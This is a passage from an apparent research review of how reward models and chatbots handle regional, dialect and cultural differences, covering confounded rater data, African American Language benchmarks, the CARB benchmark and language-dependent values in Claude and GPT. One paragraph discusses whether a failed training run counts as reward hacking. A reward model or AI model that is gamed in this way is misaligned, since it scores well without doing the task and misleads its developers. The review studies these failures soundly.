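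Once region matters, the requirement is stricter because raters from each region must judge every combination of features. For example, American and Nigerian raters would all have to judge refusals written in both American and Nigerian English. The translated survey by Zhang and colleagues did not meet this requirement.

Reward models can become less accurate well before a combination of qualities disappears entirely from the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took a public dataset in which every reply has a score for truthfulness and another for following instructions, and defined the better reply by a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. They trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons at each of several levels of correlation between the two qualities, then tested them on pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy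 was 64.5 per cent when the qualities had been uncorrelated in training, 59.7 per cent at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8 per cent at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to the middle case.

The reason is a shortage of informative pairs, those in which the two qualities differ in opposite directions. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half at zero correlation, 30 per cent at 0.6 and 14 per cent at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that unlimited data would solve this particular problem, because some informative pairs always remain.

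### An experiment with adjustable confounding

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran an experiment on confounding, using Anthropic's HH data. Raters judging helpfulness had mostly written ordinary requests, while those judging harmlessness had written prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Raters' aims therefore influenced both their prompts and their choices, as their region might. The original data lack the opposite cases, such as the choices a rater interested only in helpfulness would have made between replies to a dangerous request. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already filled these gaps with synthetic labels.

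With both kinds of label, the researchers could vary ρ, here the probability that a prompt's type matches the rater's aim. At ρ = 1, as in the original data, raters judge only prompts that match their aim. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type is random. For each of six values of ρ, they trained models on 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two aims.

They compared three designs, each a small network that took a frozen Llama model's representation of the text as input. The simplest also took the rater's aim as an input. The second built one shared representation and passed it to two scoring heads, one for each aim. The third added an adversary, a network trained to predict the aim from the shared representation. Training favoured representations that made the adversary less accurate, to remove clues about the type of prompt while keeping whatever truly affected the choice. The table gives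 each design's accuracy on new prompts whose type did not match the rater's aim, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| ρ in training | Aim as an input | Separate heads | Separate heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

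By contrast, accuracy on matching prompts rose as ρ went from 0.5 to 1, from 60.9 to 64.1 per cent for the simplest design and from 66.3 to 68.4 per cent for the design with the adversary. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have concluded that the most confounded dataset was the best one.

The adversary helped most at intermediate values of ρ, but it couldn't make up for missing data, and at ρ = 1 it did slightly worse than the simplest design. Including mismatched prompts in only a tenth of the training data raised its score from 53.5 to 58.9 per cent. If region behaves like a rater's aim, a company whose Indian raters see only Hindi prompts and whose American raters see only English ones is at ρ = 1. That company would gain more from having bilingual raters judge some of the other group's prompts than from using a more sophisticated network.

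The comparison with region is loose. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict sharply on dangerous requests, probably more than most regional standards do, and half of the labels at ρ = 0.5 are synthetic. All three designs also used information about each rater's aim, while many preference datasets do not record where a rater lives. The adversary would also be imprecise for regional norms. Removing clues to region from a representation may remove the fraud model's dependence on English, but it may also remove the information that a greeting question is about Korea.

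Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, name culture as a possible confounder and propose a statistical correction. In principle, one estimates the choice separately for each group u and then averages using the groups' overall shares:

P(choice | texts set by intervention) = Σ_u P(choice | texts, u) · P(u)

Weighting by the overall shares prevents a group from dominating the topics it asks about most. Le and colleagues used the two aims in the HH data and the discussion forums in a Reddit dataset as their groups, so they did not test culture directly. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about one to six percentage points over DPO.

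It is unclear whether the correction caused these gains. The training procedure attaches sampled group labels to each recorded choice, including labels of groups that did not make that choice, so the model may learn to ignore the labels. The held-out comparisons also came from the same datasets, so they could not show whether the model would still perform well if group and topic were no longer linked. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if important confounders are unrecorded.

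### Averaging over regions

Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, but raters from different regions would still disagree. Suppose Korean and American raters judge the same random mixture of greeting questions. Nothing in a prompt predicts who judged it, so the reward model cannot associate Korean standards with Korean prompts. It instead learns a single blend of the two groups' preferences, which gives users in Seoul and Chicago the same advice even when their customs differ. Confounding can cause the opposite error, where a model's behaviour changes with a regional cue when it should stay the same.

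Confounding does less damage to local norms when the same groups of people keep asking the same kinds of questions. If Koreans wrote and judged nearly all the Korean prompts, the model's advice will suit most people who write in Korean, though not a student in Lagos who writes in Korean. This match between users and raters doesn't protect intended norms. If the raters who judged fraud requests in one language were lenient, the model will be lenient in that language, even if its users come from the same place as its raters.

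Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, aim or mood. They proved that a model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula then ranks replies by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. In a Borda election, a candidate gets points from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For replies, it is the average probability of winning against the alternatives:

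BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where n is the number of replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any set of scores, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of replies.

The result holds because, at the minimum of the loss, each reply's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Otherwise, changing that reply's score could reduce the loss further. Predicted wins always increase with the score, so the reply that wins more often on average must have the higher score, regardless of which replies it beat or which raters supplied the wins. The proof also includes a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the ranking.

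A made-up example shows how this differs from majority rule. Suppose 60 per cent of raters come from a region where people call their in-laws by first name, and 40 per cent from one where they use a title. If one reply recommends the first name and another recommends the title, the first-name reply wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. Suppose the developers then add a clumsier version of the title reply, which all raters like less than the original. Raters in the first region still rank the first-name reply first, and raters in the second still rank it last, so it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each title reply. The original title reply wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the first-name reply and 100 per cent with the clumsier version, an average of 70 per cent. It now gets the higher score, although no rater has changed their mind. The norm that a reward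 model scores higher can therefore depend on which candidate replies the developers happened to generate.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students from low-income families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. A regional minority could be harmed in the same way on matters such as religious dietary rules. The same paper proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Giving extra weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

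Averaging is harmless when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, because the scores still rank replies by average benefit. Careless clicks may come close to this, but regional differences probably don't, because they affect some replies much more than others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stress among raters, without data. Variation that is independent from rater to rater and centred on a stable preference averages out as comparisons accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. Raters at a single labelling site may share a country, a client's instructions and working conditions, so a shift in their choices would not show which of these had caused it.

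Hidden context measurably affects reward models trained on real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the HH comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons. Training on both sets gave 25.1 per cent, which was a compromise nobody had chosen between the two standards.

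They also built reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, so that a wide range signals hidden disagreement. In one version, features of the text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer could run the same check on comparisons pooled from several countries. A low figure would mean that something missing from the input affects the choices, but the developer would need to know where the raters live to find out whether it is region.

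## Dialect and cultural labels in reward model scores

Changing a text's dialect tests for a regional proxy more cleanly than translating it, because the text stays in one language and its meaning can stay nearly the same. If a reward model has learned the intended norm, it should score a refusal to help with fraud above a helpful reply by about as much in African American Language (AAL) as in mainstream English. Most research on this question concerns AAL, whose grammar differs from that of mainstream English in regular ways, such as letting speakers leave out "is" in some sentences.

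In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that tweets in AAL were more likely than others to be labeled "offensive", both in training data and by automatic filters. Linguists had already observed that people who don't speak AAL often hear it as obscene. Raters who react this way could introduce the same bias into preference data without noticing.

### Accuracy on African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models with two to twenty billion parameters. They used RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. They removed the items containing code, which left 1,843. Two programs then converted all three texts of each item into African American Language (AAL). One applied ten grammar rules, and the other respelled words to match their pronunciation.

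AAL speakers had checked both programs in earlier work. Three of them accepted each grammar rule's output at least 91.4 per cent of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

All 17 models picked the better reply less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. Some of the errors concerned intended norms. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above the reply "1234" in mainstream English but below it in AAL. Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom, scoring a refusal above the helpful answer when the texts were in AAL. These cases are hand-picked, and Mire and colleagues don't report how often each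 kind of error occurred.

Both replies in a converted pair are in AAL, so a fixed penalty on AAL would lower both scores equally and leave the winner unchanged. Such a penalty could not have caused this drop. The models must be worse at telling the two replies apart when both are in AAL, which looks more like a poor understanding of the dialect than a bias against it.

The effect may also be an artefact of the conversion to dialect. The conversion turned the correct answer to a division problem into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and the reward model scored the wrong answer, "22.5", higher. In another reply, it changed "types of financial crimes" to "tops of financial crimes". Human readers would have trouble with these errors too. The study did not test mainstream English with the same amount of misspelling, which would have been a useful control.

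Mire and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little AAL in training. They checked with a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the language of different American groups. Its developers built it from geotagged tweets and neighbourhood census data. At least some of the preference data was public for 13 of the 17 models. The average AAL score of that data was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAL. AAL is therefore rare in these datasets, but the scores are too close together to show whether models trained on more of it did better.

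The same classifier scored the converted replies only 0.10 for AAL, up from 0.06 before conversion. By this measure, they are still far from how people write AAL, which is another reason to be cautious about the 4-point drop.

### Machine-converted and human-written pairs

Mire and colleagues next tested for a direct preference between dialects. They scored each reply in both versions and expressed the average gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d). On the converted texts, every model scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect.

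They repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly AAL tweets with mainstream English versions. On these pairs the models disagreed, with six scoring mainstream English significantly higher, nine scoring AAL significantly higher, and two showing no significant difference. One model, SOLAR, favoured mainstream English by 0.47 on the converted texts but favoured AAL by 0.65 on the human-written ones.

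The human-written pairs are better examples of AAL, but they are social media posts, and reward models are built to score replies to prompts. The researchers therefore had to score them with an empty prompt. The converted pairs have the right format but contain the conversion errors. Because the two sets differ in dialect, format and text quality, the change of sign can't be attributed to any one of these. It does show that these models don't give a lower score to everything in AAL, as the first result might suggest.

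The researchers also asked whether reward models favour replies in the user's own dialect. They gave the models an AAL prompt and compared the scores for an AAL reply and the same reply in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The gaps were similar with a mainstream prompt, from 0.39 to 0.96. The models therefore favoured mainstream replies whichever dialect the prompt was in. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English.

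Many users may want replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Whether a chatbot should mirror its user's dialect is a question about local norms, and AAL speakers disagree about it. But developers who never considered the question would still get mainstream replies as a by-product of the reward model's scores. The reward model test also used the converted texts, so their awkwardness may again explain part of the gap in scores.

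Reward models usually start out as language models, so some of their lean toward mainstream English could predate the preference data. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six language models all assigned a higher probability to a mainstream continuation than to one in African American Language (AAL), even when the preceding text was in AAL. This result also depended on the test. When the models had to choose between two continuations of an AAL text, Phi-4 chose the mainstream one 59.9 per cent of the time, Gemma-3 chose the AAL one 63.4 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even.

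Reward models may score mainstream English higher partly because it is so common in their training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar effect in reward models that give higher scores to the phrasing of particular families of language models, whether or not the reply is any better. Those families' output makes up much of the open preference data.

### Tracing the gap through training

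In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the source of such gaps at each stage of a model's development, mainly using 1,200 reasoning problems in mainstream English and AAL. The problems covered algorithms, logic, maths and planning. Recent models still do slightly worse on the AAL versions. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1 per cent of the problems in mainstream English and 88.0 per cent in AAL.

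One possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the word fragments a model reads. A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare spellings, so "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. Tweets in AAL averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their mainstream versions. In a separate collection of converted texts, Appalachian and Chicano English were also longer than standard American English, but Indian and Singaporean English were shorter.

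Yang tested whether uneven splitting causes the errors by feeding nine models the problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split the same way. The accuracy gap between dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. How a tokenizer splits the prompt is therefore not the main cause. But all nine models were trained on normally tokenized text, so the experiment does not show whether uneven splitting during training made AAL harder to learn.

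Yang also tested pretraining by comparing the gradients for the AAL and mainstream versions of a problem. A gradient is the list of small adjustments to a model's parameters that would make a document easier to predict. If a model handled the two dialects alike, the two versions should have similar gradients. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives averages over nine base models.

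| Text compared with a problem in mainstream English | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| An unrelated problem in mainstream English | 0.57 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem, random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAL | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

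Rewriting a problem in AAL changed the gradient more than replacing it with a different problem, and about as much as deleting every seventh character. Yang concludes that the dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated mainstream text. AAL was harder for the models to predict, but the comparison with unrelated problems is less striking than it seems. Pretraining teaches a model to predict exact words and spellings, so gradients depend heavily on form. The unrelated problems share a benchmark, format and standard spelling, which by itself would make their gradients alike.

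The comparison with noise is more useful for interpreting *Rejected Dialects*. The models' accuracy on the reasoning problems fell by 3.09 percentage points with AAL and by between 0.04 and 1.23 points with character noise and translations, so odd spelling alone does not seem to account for the loss. No one has made the same comparison for reward models, where it would help separate the effect of dialect from that of garbled text.

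### A preference that changes with the task

Yang also tested ten reward models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the correct answer to a problem twice, once with the problem in mainstream English and once with it in AAL. The answer was identical both times, which avoids the garbled replies of the earlier study. If x is the problem and y the answer, the gap is

Δr = r(x in mainstream English, y) − r(x in AAL, y)

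A model that scored only the meaning would have an average gap of zero. Of the ten models, five scored the answer significantly higher after the mainstream problem, three scored it significantly higher after the AAL problem, and two had no significant gap. The gap also varied by subject. Averaged over the ten models, it was +0.43 for algorithms, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, and it was not distinguishable from zero for maths. All of these effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The models also use different score scales, so those with the widest scales count most in the averages.

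Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were built on versions of the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the base model had a gap of +0.41, and the one built on the version trained to follow instructions had a gap of −0.19. A gap inherited unchanged from pretraining would have the same sign in both.

The table sets these results beside those of *Rejected Dialects* and counts the models with a significant difference in each direction.

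| Study and comparison | Mainstream English higher | AAL higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues: converted replies | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues: converted replies to an AAL prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues: human-written pairs, no prompt | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Yang: same answer, problem in either dialect | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Nearly all the models fall in the first column only for replies that a program had converted, whereas a uniform penalty would put them there in every row. The evidence fits better with reward models that use dialect as an unstable cue, whose effect depends on the model, the task and the kind of text. This is still a fault, because dialect should not affect the score of a correct answer. An effect that changes sign is also harder for developers to find, because it can cancel out in an average.

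The gaps in the last row may do little harm in training. Preference learning compares replies to the same prompt, so the gaps would change a ranking only if the prompt's dialect affected some replies more than others. Yang's results can't show whether it did, because Yang scored only one answer per problem. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying, because it means the reward model more often scored the wrong reply higher.

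In a last experiment, Yang collected word fragments that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others that occurred only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models scored each as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The dialect fragments scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average, so the models do not seem to give individual dialect words lower scores in every context. But the two lists also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" would be a strange answer to that question in any variety of English.

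### A benchmark for cultural knowledge

With dialect, the right behaviour is usually to ignore the cue. Culture is harder, because a reward model has to notice when a reply about greetings or weddings is wrong for the society in question, without being misled by the name of a country or the language of the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, built a benchmark for this called CARB. It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and has 8,576 items in four domains:

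- Commonsense knowledge, such as what to do before entering a Japanese home.
- Values, with questions from the World Values Survey.
- Safety, with prompts from collections of toxic text in several languages.
- Linguistics, mainly the meaning of idioms.

Each item has one good reply and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers tested two types of reward model. Classifier-based models, like the reward models described so far, output a number. Generative models are language models that read all four replies, write a short comparison and name the best.

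Qwen3-235B, a generative model, had the highest average score, 76.5 per cent, and seven of the top ten models were generative. The best classifier-based model scored 73.0 per cent. Safety was generally the easiest domain, with most scores near 80 per cent, and values were the hardest, with large differences between cultures.

The questions may be part of the difficulty with values. A survey can show what share of Germans agree with a statement, but a question with a single best reply reduces that distribution to one position. If 55 per cent agree, a reward model that prefers the other view is marked wrong, even though nearly half of Germans hold that view.

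Comparisons between languages are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that scores are generally higher and more consistent in languages with more training text, yet Qwen3-235B scored 79.8 per cent in Thai and only 71.5 per cent in English. They found that the bad replies in the English idiom questions were often almost as good as the right one, which made those questions harder. CARB also labels cultures by language, so Spain and Mexico share one label, and Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan share another. It therefore cannot measure whether a model applies Spain's customs to Mexican users.

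The answer key depends heavily on language models. GPT-4o turned entries from reference works such as the *Cultural Atlas* into questions and translated the survey items. Leading models wrote the good replies using the correct reference text. For the bad replies, the researchers gave models a text about another culture, such as an American one for a question about China. A reward model could therefore reject some bad replies by detecting that they describe the wrong country, even if it had learned little about the right one.

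Three students corrected the prompts by hand. Human annotators also checked 200 items per culture, using the reference texts and back-translations. They agreed 72 per cent of the time on whether the good replies were culturally appropriate and 81 per cent of the time on whether the bad ones were factually wrong. Since the annotators disagreed about more than a quarter of the good replies even with the reference texts, a reward model's score in the seventies may be close to the highest score the answer key can reliably measure.

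Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, then measured how well each copy handled cultural questions in other benchmarks. A reward model's CARB score explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in these results, while its score on M-RewardBench, a machine translation of RewardBench into 23 languages, explained less than 10 per cent. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers, so the CARB scores and the test results partly reflect the same judge's preferences. Still, the comparison suggests that a reward model passes its cultural errors on to the models trained with it, and that a translated general benchmark will miss those errors.

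### Changing the content or changing the label

A good CARB score does not show what a reward model's scores depend on, so Zhang and colleagues took good replies from the commonsense domain and altered one aspect at a time. In one example, the question, written in Chinese, is which common beliefs about Chinese people are true, and the good reply says that Chinese people value the group, harmony and close family ties. The table shows the four alterations and what the researchers expected of a sound reward model.

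| What changes | Altered reply in the example | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural content | Chinese people value individualism and personal space | Large |
| Cultural label | "People", no longer "Chinese people", value the group and harmony | Small |
| Language of the reply | The original reply in Spanish | Small |
| Phrasing | The same points in other words | Small |

The researchers measured how much each alteration changed the score. Generative models give a verdict instead of a score, so for these models the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to the reply as a continuation of the prompt. On samples from several benchmarks, this measure had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the verdicts the models gave when asked directly.

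The test covered five classifier-based and five generative reward models with a range of CARB scores. For the best classifier-based model and the two best generative ones, scores changed most when the reply became wrong and little when the label, language or phrasing changed. The other seven models' scores changed more with the label, language or phrasing than when the reply became wrong. By the definitions used here, those seven relied on surface features, of which the label and the language are potential regional proxies.

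Some of the "surface" changes also make a reply worse. A Spanish reply to a question asked in Chinese deserves a lower score, and removing the word "Chinese" from an answer about China makes it a little vaguer. Zhang and colleagues accept both points, but argue that such effects should not outweigh a change that makes the reply wrong. The problem is worse for generative models, because they give a low probability to almost any sudden switch of language, whatever they have learned about China. Rephrasing is the fairest of the three controls, and the researchers report that it generally lowered scores least.

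Sensitivity to the content change may be closer to a stereotype than to knowledge of a culture. "Chinese people value the group" is a generalisation about more than a billion people, and a model could score the altered version lower because it associates "Chinese" with "collectivism". That would still count as sensitivity to content in this test. Items about a particular custom or festival would be less open to this objection.

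The sample is also small, with 100 items each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, all from one domain. Nobody has run the test on values, where a reward model's reliance on a country's name would probably matter most.

A related experiment varied only the reply's language. The researchers translated good replies into each of the ten languages and scored every version against the original prompt. They calculated consistency as e^(−k·|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in score from the version in the prompt's language and k sets how quickly consistency falls as that difference grows. Every model was inconsistent to some degree. The top classifier-based model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma leaned towards English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these leanings come from the main language of each model's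 pretraining text. Three models that also differ in size and preference data are too few to establish this.

To test whether a weak reward model harms training, the researchers used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge while training another model. After about 100 training steps, the reward fell on both the training and test prompts, and the trained model's output became more random. They describe this as reward hacking, but a model that hacks its reward scores well without doing the task, so its training scores should have stayed high. The run looks more like training that failed for some other reason, so it is poor evidence that surface features were exploited.

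### Think-as-Locals

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative reward model to describe a suitable reply for the relevant culture before it compares the candidates. Explicit criteria, such as which relatives a guest should greet first, are meant to make the verdict depend more on content and less on labels and phrasing.

The training uses reinforcement learning. For each pair of replies, the model writes several sets of criteria and verdicts, and the algorithm makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. The reward has two terms. The correctness term, R_corr, is +1 if the verdict matches the answer key and −1 if it does not. The other term gives credit for useful criteria:

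R_appr = (1/|j|) Σ_t [log p(j_t | texts, criteria) − log p(j_t | texts)]

Here j is the correct verdict, j_t is its t-th token, |j| is its length in tokens, and "texts" means the prompt and the two replies. The term measures how much the written criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict, compared with judging without them. For a single-token verdict, the term is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the criteria raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and −0.51 if they lower it to 0.3. A model can therefore lose credit for misleading criteria even when it reaches the right verdict.

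The researchers tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RM-R1, an earlier method, also trains a reward model to reason before judging. The version shown here used the same training data as Think-as-Locals.

| Reward model | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with RM-R1 | 75.5 | 79.2 |
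| Qwen2.5-7B with Think-as-Locals | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no further training | 71.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with Think-as-Locals | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, no further training | 76.0 | 92.3 |

The gains on CARB are large, and a model with seven billion parameters outscored one with 235 billion, but most of the improvement seems to come from the data. RM-R1 scored 54.6 per cent on CARB before it was retrained on the same examples. Retraining accounted for 12.9 of the 16.2 points gained, which leaves about three points for the new reward terms and the structured criteria. The training set included cultural preference data that the researchers had compiled themselves, and if it resembles CARB in style, some of the gain may reflect that similarity.

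When Zhang and colleagues repeated the four alterations on the trained model, content changes had more influence than before and surface changes had less. The effect was strongest when the model wrote out its criteria before judging. Removing the correctness term reduced accuracy most, while removing the criteria term made the model's reasoning vary erratically in length.

The alteration test is better evidence than the benchmark score that the method reduces reliance on surface features, because a model can't pass it merely by recognising the style of the good replies. But the correctness term rewards agreement with the answer key, whoever wrote it. If the reference works describe a culture badly, the model would learn to give confident local reasons for an outsider's answer.

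## How expressed values change with the language of the prompt

Users see a reward model's effects only in the answers of language models trained with its scores, and they prompt those models in many languages. If two people ask for the same advice, one in Hindi and one in English, the answers may differ in the values they stress as well as in language, with one favoring encouragement and the other accuracy, for example. Researchers have looked for such differences by comparing real conversations and by asking a model the same question in several languages.

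### Claude in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations on Claude.ai in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language.

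The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which defined a value as a normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, and found 3,307 of them in conversations with older Claude models. For the new study, researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, reducing the list to 339. A tool running on Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation, and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

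Some values tend to appear together. Warm replies, for example, are often encouraging and less often rigorous. The researchers used dimensionality reduction, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few summary scores, and kept the four axes that captured the most variation. Each conversation has a position on each axis, and a language's position is the average over its conversations. The comparison controls for task, topic and user values. Without these controls, Claude might look warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for more help with personal matters.

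| Axis | Values at each end | Languages at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences; harm reduction, responsible guidance | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing; accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking; brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility; results orientation, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

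Claude's expressed values varied most between languages on two scales, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

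The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values that is left over after the controls, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out. If the 339 values occurred independently, four axes would capture little more than 1 per cent, so the axes reflect a real pattern. But they leave out most of the variation, and two languages could match on all four axes while differing in, say, how often Claude appeals to family duty.

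Claude also labelled its own replies. Anthropic lists polite language among the signs of warmth in Hindi and Arabic, but a polite form that seems warm to an English reader may be ordinary manners to a Hindi speaker. If Claude labelled such forms as an English speaker would, part of the result is an artefact of the labelling. The controls cover only what Claude recorded, so they may miss any differences between Hindi and English users in age, profession or tone, all of which Anthropic names as possible influences on Claude's values.

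Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages may be overrepresented in particular kinds of writing, such as professional documents. It also does not know how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms and Claude may be following them.

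### The same question in English and Chinese

Experiments can rule out differences between users, because the researcher writes every prompt. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang published such an experiment, "Cultural tendencies in generative AI", in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), they gave a series of psychological tests to GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test on each model 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

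In one test, the models picked a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues, and both chose circles that overlapped more when prompted in Chinese. In another, they read a description of someone's behaviour and judged what had caused it. They gave more weight to the person's situation in Chinese and to the person's character in English. In a third, they judged the argument that everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and so cigarettes are healthy. They were more likely to accept it as logically valid in English. All these differences match ones that psychologists have reported between Chinese and American people, and Lu and Zhang describe the effects as medium to large.

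GPT's practical advice also changed with the language of the prompt. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a prompt asking which of two slogans an insurance company should use. GPT leaned towards the slogan about "your future" when prompted in English and the one about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that each test had only 4 to 12 items. Running an item 100 times shows how stable the model's answer to it is, but not whether other items would give the same result. With so few items, one loosely translated sentence could shift the average.

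One study used its own tests, with 30 to 60 items each, on eight newer models. In one test, the models estimated how likely situations such as a quarrel were to improve. The language of the prompt explained 0.02 per cent of the variation in their estimates, while adding a remark that people grow and change explained 54 per cent. In a test about the causes of behaviour, three of the eight models gave significantly different ratings in the two languages. GPT and ERNIE gave lower ratings in Chinese, and Qwen gave higher ones. In a task that involved choosing circles, only ERNIE still chose differently in Chinese.

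These results weaken the original claim without refuting it. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. In their sample prompt, Sun and Wang also tell the model not to assume unstated details such as cultural background, and they say their behaviour test asked for the answers of an "average Chinese person". Either instruction could hide an effect of language. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made the models' English answers resemble their Chinese ones.

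Translation alone can make a model's answers differ between languages. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate people and AI systems on various qualities. In English, the models rated people 0.435 points higher than AI systems for emotional perceptiveness, but in Chinese the gap disappeared. When the researchers translated the Chinese terms back into English, they found that the phrase for this quality meant consideration for others, so the models may have been answering consistently about two different qualities.

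A better design varies language and place separately. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o read about a friend with symptoms of depression, who lived in either China or the United States, and rated how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. The rating averaged 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. The friend's country made no significant difference. Access to therapy and attitudes towards it depend on where the friend lives, so the country would be a better reason to change the advice than the language. ChatGPT-4o's ratings changed with the language instead, as they would if the model used language as a proxy for region, although the wording of the Chinese prompt could also have contributed.

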